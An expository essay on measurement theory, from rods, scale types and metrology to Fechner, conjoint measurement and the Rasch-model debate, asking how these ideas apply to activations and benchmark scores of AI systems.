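# Can measurement theory be extended from physical quantities to the internal states of AI systems?

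## What makes a number a measurement?

Measurement theory is the study of when numbers can represent properties of things. Physicists, mathematicians, philosophers and psychologists have worked on it since the 1880s, first for length, mass and time, and later for loudness, preference and intelligence. Suppes (2009), in *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, divided the subject into two problems: justifying the assignment of numbers to objects, and determining how much of that assignment is arbitrary, like the choice between grams and pounds. Researchers now assign numbers to AI systems too, from chip voltages to reasoning scores, and both problems are open for many of those numbers.

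Measurement needs a theory because arithmetic that holds for numbers may not hold for the quantities they represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that 60 is twice 30, but water at 60 °C is not twice as hot as water at 30 °C. Zero on the Celsius scale marks the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat. The ratio of the two temperatures is 2 in Celsius, about 1.6 in Fahrenheit (140 to 86), and about 1.1 in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The step from 30 °C to 60 °C is three times the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 54 and 18 degrees, which is also three to one.

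Some of the arithmetic on a thermometer reading carries information about heat, and some reflects only the choice of scale. When people rate their agreement from 1 to 7 on a questionnaire, even the differences between ratings may be meaningless, because nobody has shown that going from 5 to 6 adds as much agreement as going from 6 to 7. In 1887, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz asked what it means, objectively, to express relations between real objects as numbers with units, and under what conditions people may do it. The most influential answer so far is the representational theory of measurement.

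### Rods

According to the representational theory, to measure things is to assign them numbers in a way that preserves the observed relations among them. Diez (1997), in *A Hundred Years of Numbers*, dates the mature form of the theory to a 1951 paper by Suppes. Suppes, David Krantz, Duncan Luce and Amos Tversky then developed it in the three volumes of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971–1990).

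Length is the standard case. Take a set A of straight rigid rods, and suppose that nobody has a ruler yet. There are two things to do with the rods. One is to lay a beside b and see which sticks out. Write a ≽ b when a is at least as long as b, a ≻ b when it is strictly longer, and a ≈ b when neither sticks out. The other is to lay a and b end to end, which makes a new, longer rod, a ∘ b. Measurement theorists call this joining concatenation. No numbers have come in so far, only observations. In Suppes's version the observations have to satisfy these axioms, for all rods a, b, c and d:

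- Weak order: any two rods are comparable, and if a ≽ b and b ≽ c then a ≽ c.
- Weak associativity: a ∘ (b ∘ c) ≈ (a ∘ b) ∘ c. It makes no difference which joint comes first.
- Monotonicity: a ≽ b if and only if a ∘ c ≽ b ∘ c, and likewise with c on the other side. Adding the same rod to both never changes which is longer.
- The Archimedean condition: if a ≻ b, then for any c and d there is a whole number n such that na ∘ c ≽ nb ∘ d, where na means n copies of a in a row. However slight the advantage of a over b, enough repetitions of it make up for any head start.
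- Positivity: a ∘ b ≻ a. Every rod adds something.

The first four axioms hold if and only if there is a function φ that gives every rod a real number such that

(i) a ≽ b exactly when φ(a) ≥ φ(b), and

(ii) φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

If positivity also holds, all the numbers are greater than zero. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem, and measurement based on this one is called extensive measurement. The "only if" half holds because sums of real numbers obey all these rules, so any rods that such sums represent must obey them too. The "if" half requires a construction, which is roughly what a carpenter does. We pick a rod u as the unit and lay ten copies of a in a row beside a row of copies of u. If the row of a's reaches past 24 units but falls short of 25, then a is between 2.4 and 2.5 units long. If a hundred copies reach past 247 units but fall short of 248, a is between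 2.47 and 2.48. The Archimedean condition guarantees that enough copies of u will reach the end of any row of a's, so the bounds always exist, and they narrow to a single number as we use more copies of a. That number is φ(a) when φ(u) = 1. Monotonicity and associativity are then used to show that the number for two rods laid end to end is the sum of their separate numbers.

The mathematics goes back to a 1901 paper by Otto Hölder, which Michell and Ernst (1996) translated into English as *The Axioms of Quantity and the Theory of Measurement*. Hölder's theorem, in its modern form, is that any ordered system with an addition-like operation and inverses maps into the real numbers in a way that preserves order and addition, provided the system satisfies the Archimedean condition.

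Suppose a second function φ′ also satisfies (i) and (ii). The rows of rods have not changed, so the same bounds apply, and a is still between 2.47 and 2.48 times u. The ratio of a to u is therefore the same under both functions, and only the number assigned to u can differ. This means φ′ = αφ for some positive α. This is the uniqueness theorem for length, and it explains why converting inches to centimetres takes only one multiplication.

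Representing concatenation by addition is also a convention. We could replace φ(a) with ψ(a) = 2 to the power φ(a), so that laying rods end to end corresponded to multiplying their numbers. These numbers would still represent order and concatenation. Suppes points out that there is no mathematical basis for preferring the additive version. People choose it because it is convenient, and the uniqueness theorem holds only after they have made that choice.

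The axioms are claims about the world, and they can fail if the operation changes. Mixing two cups of water at 30 °C gives water at 30 °C. If mixing were the concatenation operation for temperature, an additive φ would have to satisfy φ(a) + φ(a) = φ(a), which makes every temperature zero. Mixing still preserves a lot of structure, but it combines temperatures as an average.

Even rods satisfy the axioms only approximately. If the eye cannot see differences below half a millimetre, rod a may look equal to b, and b to c, even though a is visibly longer than c, by eight tenths of a millimetre. Observed equality is therefore not transitive, and the first axiom fails for the raw observations. Nobody has an unlimited supply of perfect copies of a rod, either. Suppes deals with the supply problem by giving separate axioms for finite, equally spaced sets of objects, such as a box of standard weights,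 and with limited discrimination by building approximate versions of the theory. But Suppes also warns that the axioms leave out most of what it takes to make the weights, a craft that people learn by apprenticeship.

### What survives a change of scale

Many attributes have an order but no obvious way of adding. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a recipe for turning someone's preferences into numbers. The first item gets any positive number, such as 1 for coffee. If the person prefers tea to coffee, tea gets half a point more, 1.5. If water then falls between them, it gets the midpoint, 1.25. These numbers match the ranking, but so would 1 for coffee, 2 for water and 100 for tea, or any other strictly increasing function of the original numbers. The gaps between the numbers are therefore a by-product of the recipe.

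In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by this kind of freedom into nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. Later writers usually add the absolute scale.

| Scale type | Permitted changes to the numbers | What stays the same | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Phone numbers, footballers' shirts |
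| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Order | Mohs hardness of minerals, Beaufort wind scale |
| Interval | x → αx + β, with α > 0 | Ratios of differences | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
| Ratio | x → αx, with α > 0 | Ratios | Mass, length, electric current |
| Absolute | None | Everything | Counts, relative frequencies |

Anyone who takes a variable to be on an interval scale makes empirical assumptions about it, as Narens (1981) notes, and those assumptions can be false, so analysts can't choose freely from the scale types in the table. Length is on a ratio scale because rods behave as the axioms describe. An analyst who declares a questionnaire score to be on an interval scale assumes that something in the respondents behaves in a comparable way.

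Scale types provide a test for statements that involve measured numbers. Such a statement is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. "This rod is twice as long as that one" passes because multiplying both lengths by 2.54 doesn't change their ratio. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" fails when it refers to Celsius readings. A statement that fails is still intelligible, but its truth depends on which of several equally good scales the speaker chose.

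This problem arises most often with averages. Suppose a teacher marks essays on a scale that records only their order. Ann's two essays get 1 and 5, and Ben's get 2 and 3. Ann's mean is 3 and Ben's is 2.5, so Ann seems to be ahead. The teacher could relabel the marks 1, 2, 3 and 5 as 1, 4, 5 and 6 without changing the ranking of the essays, so the new marks would contain all the information that the old ones did. But Ann's mean would then be 3.5 and Ben's 4.5, so Ben would seem to be ahead.

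| | Original marks | Mean | Relabelled marks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 5 | 3 | 1, 6 | 3.5 |
| Ben | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 4, 5 | 4.5 |

The essays give no basis for choosing between the two verdicts. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes Stevens's view that it is "of questionable propriety" to compute means and standard deviations when the operations behind the data determine only rank order. Some comparisons of ordinal means are still informative. If Ann's marks had been 2 and 5 and Ben's 1 and 3, her better essay would beat his better one and her worse essay his worse one, so no order-preserving relabelling could put Ben's mean ahead. Medians are safer too, at least for an odd number of marks, because relabelling leaves the same essay in the middle.

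Dividing one number by another can hide the same mistake. Suppes imagines a psychologist who divides children's scores on a purely ordinal test by their ages. A seven-year-old with a score of 3 gets 3/7, which is less than the 7/12 of a twelve-year-old with a score of 7. Changing the 3 to a 6 keeps the scores in the same order, but the younger child now gets 6/7 and comes out ahead. The test scores are still only ordinal, even though age is on a ratio scale.

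People disagree about which scales in the table count as measurement. The physicist Norman Campbell, whose book on the subject came out in 1920, thought that classifying and ordering did not provide enough structure to justify using numbers. Stevens counted any consistent, non-random assignment of numbers as measurement. The measurement profession's official vocabulary includes ordinal quantities, such as octane numbers, but excludes nominal properties, such as the colour of a paint sample. The choice of definition matters less than which changes of scale are allowed for a particular number, because those determine which conclusions anyone can draw from it.

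### Measuring one thing by way of another

Campbell's more lasting contribution was to distinguish fundamental from derived measurement. In fundamental measurement, people find a way to order and concatenate objects by the attribute itself, as when they compare the lengths of rods and lay them end to end, and they need no earlier measurement of anything else. In derived measurement, they use a law or stable relation to infer the attribute from others, as when they infer density from mass and volume, or temperature from the volume of a column of mercury.

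An attribute does not need spatial parts to count as fundamental. Electrical resistance has none, but connecting two resistors in series combines their resistances in a way that behaves like addition, and Campbell accepted this as a concatenation. So whether a magnitude is fundamental or derived depends on which operations people have discovered so far. In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey added another option, conjoint measurement, which builds interval scales for two attributes from the order of their joint effects, without concatenation.

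A derived measurement depends on the law used to derive it. A mercury thermometer gives equal steps of temperature only if mercury expands evenly as it warms, and the physicist Ernst Mach observed in 1896 that different thermometric fluids do not expand in proportion to one another. Anyone who reads temperature off a column of fluid therefore assumes something about how that fluid expands.

### From a reading to a result

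In the representational theory, a representation theorem guarantees that a good assignment of numbers exists, but it does not establish whether the number on a particular dial belongs to that assignment. Rizza, who defends measurement theory against several philosophical critics, agrees that calibration and error are not an integral part of the mathematical work. Mari (2022), in *Measurement*, argues that if consistent representation were enough, a person who ordered some things by opinion and labelled them accordingly would have measured them. Mari says that people have historically also required that the result depend on the object and that different people in different places be able to interpret it in the same way. A calculation on paper does not qualify, since measurement involves comparing the actual object, directly or indirectly, with a standard.

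The vocabulary for this side of the subject comes from metrology, the science of measurement and its application. Eight international organisations maintain this vocabulary through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The current edition is the *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012). A few of its terms come up whenever people argue about whether they have measured something.

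The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. The word "intends" was new in this edition, and it makes a practical difference. Suppose an engineering drawing specifies the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the workshop is at 23 °C. A one-metre rod will be about 0.035 millimetres longer in the workshop than at the specified temperature. Even a perfect reading there gives the wrong value for the measurand until someone corrects it for temperature. An instrument can also change the quantity it measures. A voltmeter that draws too much current lowers the voltage across the battery it is testing, so the engineer has to calculate what the voltage would be without the meter.

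Philosophers of measurement distinguish indications from outcomes. An indication is the instrument's final state, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a multiple-choice form. An outcome is a claim about the object being measured, such as that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. Inferring an outcome from an indication requires a model of the measuring process, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the same indication can support different outcomes under different models. Someone who takes a thermometer out of a patient's mouth after five seconds has an indication, but needs to know how slowly the thermometer warms up to judge whether the patient has a fever.

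Calibration supplies part of that model in two steps. First, a technician puts a thermometer into baths at known temperatures of 20.0 °C and 40.0 °C, and it displays 20.4 and 40.4. Second, the technician inverts this relation to get temperatures from readings, so a later reading of 31.4 gives a result of 31.0 °C. Metrologists point out that many people call only the first step calibration, although the second step produces the results.

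The baths' known temperatures come from earlier calibrations. A result is traceable when an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. In Suppes's example, a chemist who reports that a sample of iron salt weighs 1.679 grams has established only a ratio between the sample and a brass or steel weight in a box. To state the result in grams, the chemist relies on the manufacturer's certificate that the weight is one thousandth of the standard kilogram, which was then a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Since 2019 the chain has ended in a fixed value of the Planck constant. Each calibration in the chain adds to the uncertainty, which the JCGM defines as a parameter for the spread of values that people attribute to the measurand, given the information they used.

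Some of the uncertainty in a measurement comes from how the quantity is defined. If the definition of a rod's length doesn't specify a temperature, no instrument can determine the length more precisely than the amount the rod expands over the temperatures the definition allows. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty and treat it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of the quantity as defined. It is small for rods, but it could easily be the largest source of uncertainty for an attribute like reasoning, which people define in a few words if at all.

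Metrologists still disagree about how to define their basic terms. One of the two JCGM working groups wanted the next edition of the vocabulary to define uncertainty as the doubt about a measurand's value that remains after measuring. According to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about 450 people gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds favoured the change, but half also wanted more justification for it. The groups could not agree, and the draft the committee sent out for a vote in January 2026 kept the old definition. The working group on uncertainty also held a workshop on artificial intelligence in November 2025 and concluded that metrologists and AI researchers needed a shared terminology.

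### The levels of an AI system

Most of the AI terms that matter here describe the same machine at different levels. One example of such a machine is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot.

At the lowest level, an AI system runs on chips whose circuits hold voltages and charges. Engineers design these circuits so that a value in one band counts as a 0 and a value in another band counts as a 1. An engineer with calibrated equipment can measure the voltages in the ordinary physical sense, in volts and with a stated uncertainty.

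Groups of zeros and ones encode numbers, and the most important of these are the weights. A neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers, and each unit takes in numbers from the layer before. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Suppose a unit receives 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −0.6 and a constant of 0.1. The sum is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. A common function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this unit passes on 0.5. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large model has billions or more, in small steps that improve the model's performance on examples. After training, the weights normally stay the same.

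The 0.5 in the example is an activation, the number that a unit computes for a given input, so it changes with the input. Researchers usually use "internal state" to mean the list of all activations at some layer, and they look there for signs that a model represents a fact or is planning something.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is a probability for each token that might come next, computed from the activations of its last layer. The surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of several paragraphs takes hundreds of these rounds.

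The last level is behaviour over many tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Words like "capability", "preference" and "reasoning" normally refer to something people infer from patterns in this behaviour, sometimes along with the activations.

Reading errors are a minor problem for most of these numbers. A researcher with access to a model can copy an activation to its last stored digit, a precision no metrologist can reach with the length of a rod. But in metrology's terms, an activation is an indication. To turn it into a measurement outcome, a researcher has to name the quantity being measured (the measurand) and supply a measurement model that relates the activation to it. Benchmark scores raise the same difficulty. A model that answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly has answered twice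 as many as one that answers 40, because counting gives an absolute scale. Whether it has twice the ability, or whether "twice the ability" means anything, depends on facts about ability that the count does not contain.

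## How was measurement extended from physics to psychology, and did the extension succeed?

Psychologists had to ask what their numbers stood for long before anyone scored a language model. In 1860 the German physicist Gustav Fechner published methods for measuring the intensity of sensations, which nobody can concatenate, or lay end to end, like rods. More than a century of argument then produced a sound theory of how to measure an attribute without concatenation, but psychologists have seldom used it to check the attributes they say they measure, such as intelligence, attitudes and reading ability.

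### Fechner's units

Fechner used series of stimuli, such as lights, each just noticeably stronger than the one before. He counted every just noticeable step as one unit of sensation. By this count, sensation grows with the logarithm of physical intensity, so each doubling of a light's intensity adds the same amount of perceived brightness.

Michell (1997) argues in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* that Fechner's reasoning has a gap. Even if neighbouring steps are equal, two steps together may not make a difference twice the size of one. Fechner took the doubling to be true by definition, but an experiment could have tested it. Suppose six sounds are numbered from 1 to 6 in order of loudness. A listener judges the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 4 to 5, and the step from 2 to 3 equal to the step from 5 to 6. If differences in loudness add up,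 the listener must also judge the step from 1 to 3 equal to the step from 4 to 6. Real listeners might not, in which case loudness differences would not add up the way lengths do.

Some of Fechner's contemporaries thought no experiment could show that sensations are measurable, though Fechner dismissed philosophical objections as writing in the sand. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, quotes the physiologist Johannes von Kries, who found it "simply unfathomable" that one pain could be exactly ten times as strong as another. The mathematician Jules Tannery gave the example of an object that heats up in someone's hand until the feeling of warmth turns into pain. Pain is a different kind of feeling, so it makes little sense to call it a larger amount of warmth.

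In 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science delivered its final report on whether sensations could be estimated quantitatively. Norman Campbell, whose account of fundamental measurement required concatenation, was an influential member. The committee considered a scale of loudness that S. S. Stevens had built from listeners' judgements, such as that one tone was half as loud as another. The members who weren't psychologists agreed that such methods weren't measurement, because nobody had shown that sensations add.

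Stevens answered in 1946 with the broad definition, which counts any consistent rule for assigning numbers as measurement. He combined it with operationism, the doctrine that a scientific concept means the operations people use to identify it. On this view, if a listener says that one tone is half as loud as another, that response is all that "half as loud" means. Michell writes that T. W. Reese was almost the only psychologist of that generation who tried to meet the objection with experiments. Stevens's definition prevailed, and when Michell looked through the psychology library of a European university, 39 of the 44 books that defined measurement followed its pattern.

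Michell objects that Stevens's definition requires only a procedure for estimating an attribute's levels, when researchers must also find out whether the attribute is quantitative, meaning that its levels have real differences or ratios and not just an order. AI researchers can skip that second task in the same way. If they define reasoning as the score on a reasoning benchmark, they have a rule for assigning numerals, but no experiment could then show that the score measures something else.

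### Measurement from order alone

Luce and Tukey's theory of conjoint measurement showed that Campbell's requirements for measurement were too strict. The theory applies when two attributes jointly produce an effect that people can rank. For example, an experimenter might play a tone through headphones at one of three intensities in the left ear (a, b or c) and one of three in the right (x, y or z). A listener ranks the nine combinations from 1, the quietest, to 9, the loudest, without having to say how much louder one is than another.

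| First listener | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| c | 6 | 8 | 9 |

We want numbers φ for the left-ear intensities and ψ for the right-ear ones such that one combination is louder than another exactly when its sum φ + ψ is greater. For this listener, we can use 0, 3 and 6 for a, b and c, and 0, 2 and 4 for x, y and z. The sums are 0, 2, 4 in the first row, 3, 5, 7 in the second and 6, 8, 10 in the third, which puts the combinations in the listener's order.

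Whether such numbers exist depends on a few conditions. One is independence, which requires that the left-ear intensities keep the same order of loudness whatever the right ear hears, and vice versa. In the table, this means that ranks rise along every row and down every column. If c were louder than b alongside x but quieter alongside y, the left-ear intensities would have no single order for numbers to represent. Independence establishes only an order for each attribute.

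Double cancellation is the condition that separates quantity from order. The first listener ranks (b, x) above (a, y), 3 against 2, and (c, y) above (b, z), 8 against 7. If loudness follows sums, then

φ(b) + ψ(x) > φ(a) + ψ(y), and

φ(c) + ψ(y) > φ(b) + ψ(z).

Add the two lines together. Both φ(b) and ψ(y) now stand on each side, so they cancel, and what remains is φ(c) + ψ(x) > φ(a) + ψ(z). The listener therefore has to rank (c, x) above (a, z), and does, 6 against 4. Now take someone else:

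| Second listener | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| b | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| c | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Ranks still rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. The two comparisons that start the argument also come out as before, 3 against 2 and 8 against 7. But this listener ranks (c, x) below (a, z), 4 against 6, and no values for the two ears can produce that order. Stretching or squeezing the loudness scale won't help, because the argument depends only on ranks.

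A single table of this size is a weak test. There are 42 ways to fill it with the ranks 1 to 9 so that they rise along rows and down columns, and only six of them violate double cancellation. A listener who satisfied independence but otherwise ranked at random, with all 42 equally likely, would pass six times in seven. Larger tables are stricter tests. A table with five levels of each attribute contains 100 three-by-three tables, all of which must satisfy double cancellation, and the full table must also satisfy further cancellation conditions that involve more cells.

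Passing is still not enough for an interval scale. The first listener's ranks also fit left-ear values of 0, 3 and 5.5, so they don't show whether the step from b to c is as large as the step from a to b. Luce and Tukey's theory therefore adds solvability, the condition that any change in intensity at one ear can be exactly offset by a change at the other. The experimenter picks two right-ear intensities, x and y, and a starting intensity for the left ear. The experimenter then finds the higher left-ear intensity that sounds as loud with x as the starting intensity does with y, and repeats the procedure from there. Each step on the left offsets the same change on the right, so the steps are equal. As with rods, the Archimedean condition ensures that enough of these steps will pass any given intensity.

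When all the conditions hold, additive numbers exist for both attributes. Under the uniqueness theorem, φ can change only to αφ + β and ψ only to αψ + γ, with the same positive α. Both attributes are then on interval scales with a common unit, without any concatenation. This also works for effects that multiply, since logarithms turn products of positive numbers into sums.

Solvability and the Archimedean condition refer to unlimited supplies of intensities, so no finite experiment can test them directly. Experimenters can test the cancellation conditions, and some psychologists have built interval scales this way, though much less often than the theory's founders hoped.

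### Noise and the Rasch model

One reason is that people are inconsistent. A listener may rank two close combinations differently on Monday and Tuesday, and a student who knows how to do long division sometimes makes a mistake. Conjoint measurement makes no allowance for error, so a single accidental reversal can violate an axiom.

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that designs and analyses tests, deals with this through probabilities. Item response theory models the chance of a given answer as a function of a latent variable, an attribute that nobody observes and that researchers infer from patterns of responses. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the simplest such model in 1960. If a person has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, then

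log [p / (1 − p)] = θ − δ,

where p is the probability of a correct answer. The left side is the log-odds of success. When ability equals difficulty the log-odds are 0 and p is 50%. With ability one unit above difficulty p is 73%, and with ability one unit below it is 27%. A student who is one unit abler than another has odds of success about 2.7 times as high on every question, easy or hard.

The right side adds one number for the person and one for the question (the difficulty with its sign reversed), so a table of the model's probabilities, with people as rows and questions as columns, satisfies every cancellation condition. Many psychometricians, including Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, therefore see the Rasch model as conjoint measurement that allows for error.

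Critics reply that conjoint measurement starts from observed relations, while the probabilities in a Rasch table are hypothetical, since a researcher sees only that a student got a question right once, not how likely the student was to do so. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) responds to one such critic, Andrew Kyngdon. It concedes that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint representation, but maintains that the model could produce one in principle.

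The concession matters in practice because fitting a model always produces numbers. A reader commenting on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* (2019) pointed out that the procedure finds the best additive description of the data even if the data aren't additive, so the ability estimates it produces are not evidence that ability is a quantity. Any evidence has to come from how well the model fits, and psychologists disagree about what a good fit proves. Researchers now fit item response models to AI systems too, so the same disagreement applies to those results.

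### The untested hypothesis

Michell accuses psychometricians of assuming that psychological attributes are quantitative, without seriously trying to test the assumption and hardly recognising that they have made it (*Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, 2008). He had made the accusation in 2000, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh wrote their article in reply to that earlier version.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh don't defend classical test theory, the older approach. It treats a test score as a true score plus error, and defines the true score as the average over an endless series of independent repetitions of the test. Nobody can repeat a test that way, because the person taking it would remember the questions. The definition also fits any test, so data can't refute it. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that item response models are different because they often fail to fit the data, and researchers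 then reject them.

They grant that such a failure does not show that the assumption of quantity is the false one. The Rasch model also assumes that the answers depend on a single attribute and that the curve linking ability to success has a particular shape, so a bad fit could mean that any one of these assumptions is false. But scientists always test several hypotheses together, a point philosophers call the Quine–Duhem thesis, so in this respect psychometrics would be no more pathological than physics.

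Borsboom and Mellenbergh also question why cancellation should matter so much. Suppose intelligence is a real quantity, and a badly written question leads the brightest people to give a subtler answer than the official one. That question may then be harder than another for very intelligent people but easier for everyone else. Additivity fails, and double cancellation may fail too, but intelligence is still quantitative. If attributes are real properties that exist before anyone measures them, as Michell thinks, then the cancellation tests are useful checks but can't be part of the definition of measurement.

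*Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (Michell, 2004) answers that the charge was against scientists, not models. Michell examined how six textbooks on test theory explain a bad fit between model and data. They cite questions that tap several abilities or that discriminate unequally, but none mentions that the attribute might not be quantitative. Test designers also drop questions that spoil the fit, which makes a good fit less impressive.

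Worse, data can fit a quantitative model even when the underlying attribute is only ordered. Michell wrote a set of attitude statements with a purely ordinal structure, and people's responses to them almost perfectly fitted a model that allows no response error. Other researchers got similar results when they used Rasch models with questions based on Jean Piaget's stage theory of child development, which isn't quantitative.

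Michell argues that psychometricians derive the units they most want from the slips and guesses in students' answers, which they know least about. A student who never slipped or guessed would get every question below a certain difficulty right and every question above it wrong, so the answers would show only that the student's ability lies between two questions. Distances appear in a Rasch analysis because real students are erratic, and the model assumes that their chance of success falls along a particular curve as questions get harder. That curve reflects the spacing of the attribute if the model is true, but creates a spacing that isn't there if the attribute is only ordered.

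Michell has the better case on whether a good fit establishes that an attribute is quantitative, because it can't if ordinal attributes also produce good fits. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right, though, that a failed cancellation test doesn't prove an attribute isn't quantitative, because the two attributes might interact. Vessonen argues in *Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement* that both approaches are partial and deal with different aspects of measurement, so a researcher can accept both without contradiction.

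None of these writers was discussing AI, but their arguments can be applied to it. The complaint that nobody has tested the hypothesis applies to language models as much as to students. Being able to copy a model's weights does not test the hypothesis, but it makes the test much easier to run. An endless series of independent repetitions is a thought experiment for people, but it is close to an ordinary procedure for a model, because a researcher can reset the model after each attempt so that no attempt affects the next. With ten thousand attempts at one question, the researcher can estimate the model's success rate to within about one percentage point, which makes probabilities that are hypothetical for a student very nearly observable for a model.

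A researcher could test a model saved at three stages of training on arithmetic problems of three lengths and rank the nine success rates. If the rates ranked like the second listener's tones, no scales for training and length would make the two effects add. The researcher would then have to decide whether this was because training and length interact or because the ability is not a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe this choice.

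Michell's argument about error is more troubling for AI than for people, because engineers choose how much error there is. A setting called temperature, unrelated to heat, controls how randomly the program picks each token. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same model gives essentially the same answer every time. Success rates become 0 or 1, and only order is left. Higher settings produce intermediate success rates, but their spacing depends partly on the setting.

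If a model's whole answer is one of two tokens, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds on every question, which only changes the unit. When the model writes out a long solution first, no such rule holds, and a new temperature may also change the relative distances between questions. An ability on a Rasch scale would then describe the model at a given temperature, and a researcher comparing two models would have to justify the temperature used for each.

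### Control over the attribute

Günter Trendler thinks psychology cannot carry out the tests Michell asks for. To discover a quantitative law, experimenters have to produce the same state repeatedly and change one factor while holding the rest constant. Georg Ohm managed this with electric currents and magnetic needles. According to Trendler, nobody can control mental phenomena well enough to do the same in psychology.

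A reader commenting on Gelman's *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* objects that if measurement required perfect sameness, physicists couldn't measure anything either, since Ohm's needles never pointed in exactly the same direction twice. The reader adds that experimental psychologists have worked on controlling conditions since the nineteenth century and have methods for checking whether a manipulation affects only the intended process.

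In *The cat came back* (2012), Markus and Borsboom make the more general criticism that Trendler confuses what has to be true for measurement to be possible with what researchers have to know. An attribute could be quantitative even if no one had found a way to isolate it. They also say that Trendler's argument, if it worked, would rule out qualitative claims about the mind as well as measurements. That seems right, since someone who can never recognise the same mental state twice can't classify people as anxious or calm either.

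In 2019 Trendler argued against conjoint measurement itself. He claimed that levels of an attribute like ability can be determined only through other quantities that indicate them, so ordering joint effects gains nothing over ordinary derived measurement. This time Michell defended the theory. In *Conjoint measurement underdone*, Michell (2019) replied that Trendler confuses the series of equal steps an experimenter constructs with the equal steps that exist in any quantitative attribute, whether or not anyone has constructed them. Conjoint measurement presumes only the second. So Michell, the best-known critic of psychometrics, believes that its central hypothesis is testable and that psychologists could proceed to test it.

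Lack of control is the objection to measuring minds that applies least to AI, because engineers have far more control over a model than Ohm had over his electrical experiments. An engineer can load the same weights on two machines, give both the same input, and get the same activations apart from rounding. The engineer can also change one number in the middle of a calculation, see how the output changes, and then restore the number.

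But controlling the numbers in a model doesn't yet mean controlling its abilities. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) starts from the condition that a reading validly measures an attribute only if the attribute causes the reading. Both sides of the psychological debate should accept this condition. On the account of causation Eronen uses, it means that changing the attribute, and nothing else that affects the reading, would change the reading.

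Eronen's example is impaired concentration, a common item in mental health questionnaires. Some patients who report it mean that their mind goes blank, others that intrusive thoughts interrupt them, and others that they drift off topic. These experiences have different causes and effects. A questionnaire that combines them in one score isn't measuring impaired concentration, because no single mental state produces the answers.

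Statistics alone can't show whether intelligence tests measure one general ability. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have often taken this as a sign of such an ability. A rival theory attributes the same correlations to several mental components that strengthen one another as a child develops. Eronen points out that factor analysis, the standard statistical technique, can't tell such causal structures apart.

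Researchers can go beyond correlations with a neural network, because they can damage or alter one component and see which abilities change. But they usually can't alter reasoning alone. An edit that lowers a model's score on logic puzzles may do so by damaging its ability to read long sentences. Trendler's practical obstacle therefore largely disappears for AI, but Eronen's remains, because it comes from not knowing what "reasoning" refers to in the machine.

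### Attributes that may have only an order

Psychological attributes may have no distances between their levels. This is a modern version of von Kries's objection, which psychologists call the quantity objection, and no improvement in control would answer it. It goes further than the complaint that current tests are crude. Someone who suspects that a happiness questionnaire compresses the top of the scale still assumes that happiness has distances for the questionnaire to distort.

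Larroulet Philippi separates several versions of this objection to psychological measurement. In the first, an object's quantity must be the sum of its parts' quantities, as a wall's mass is the sum of its bricks' masses. That would rule out temperature and density, so nobody can defend it now. The second appeals to what people can conceive, and fails to persuade anyone who, like Fechner, conceives of things differently. In the third, the causes behind different levels must all be of one kind, but animals of one species can be fitter for different reasons, such as longer legs or better sight. The most plausible version, which Michell revived, is about homogeneity.

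Michell's example is a scale of how independently elderly people can live, based on twelve activities, including climbing stairs, bathing, walking and dressing. A person who can do everything another can, and at least one thing more, is more independent, so there is an order. But the difference between being able and unable to climb stairs is not the same kind of thing as the difference between being able and unable to bathe, so on this view it makes no sense to ask which is larger. Michell thinks abilities are similar. Moderately hard mathematics problems require something that easy ones don't, and very hard problems require something different again, so the two increases in ability aren't amounts of the same thing.

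Larroulet Philippi finds that the argument proves too much, because it would deny the attribute even the complete order that Michell grants it. If independence is nothing but a set of capacities, then two people who lost theirs in different sequences can't be compared. For example, if one can climb stairs but not bathe and the other can bathe but not climb stairs, neither is more independent.

The main reply is that psychometricians can treat an ability as a theoretical quantity that helps to cause people's performances, rather than as the list of things people can do. Physicists treat quantities they can't observe directly in the same way. The claim that such a quantity exists is then a hypothesis that gains or loses support over time as researchers use it to make predictions.

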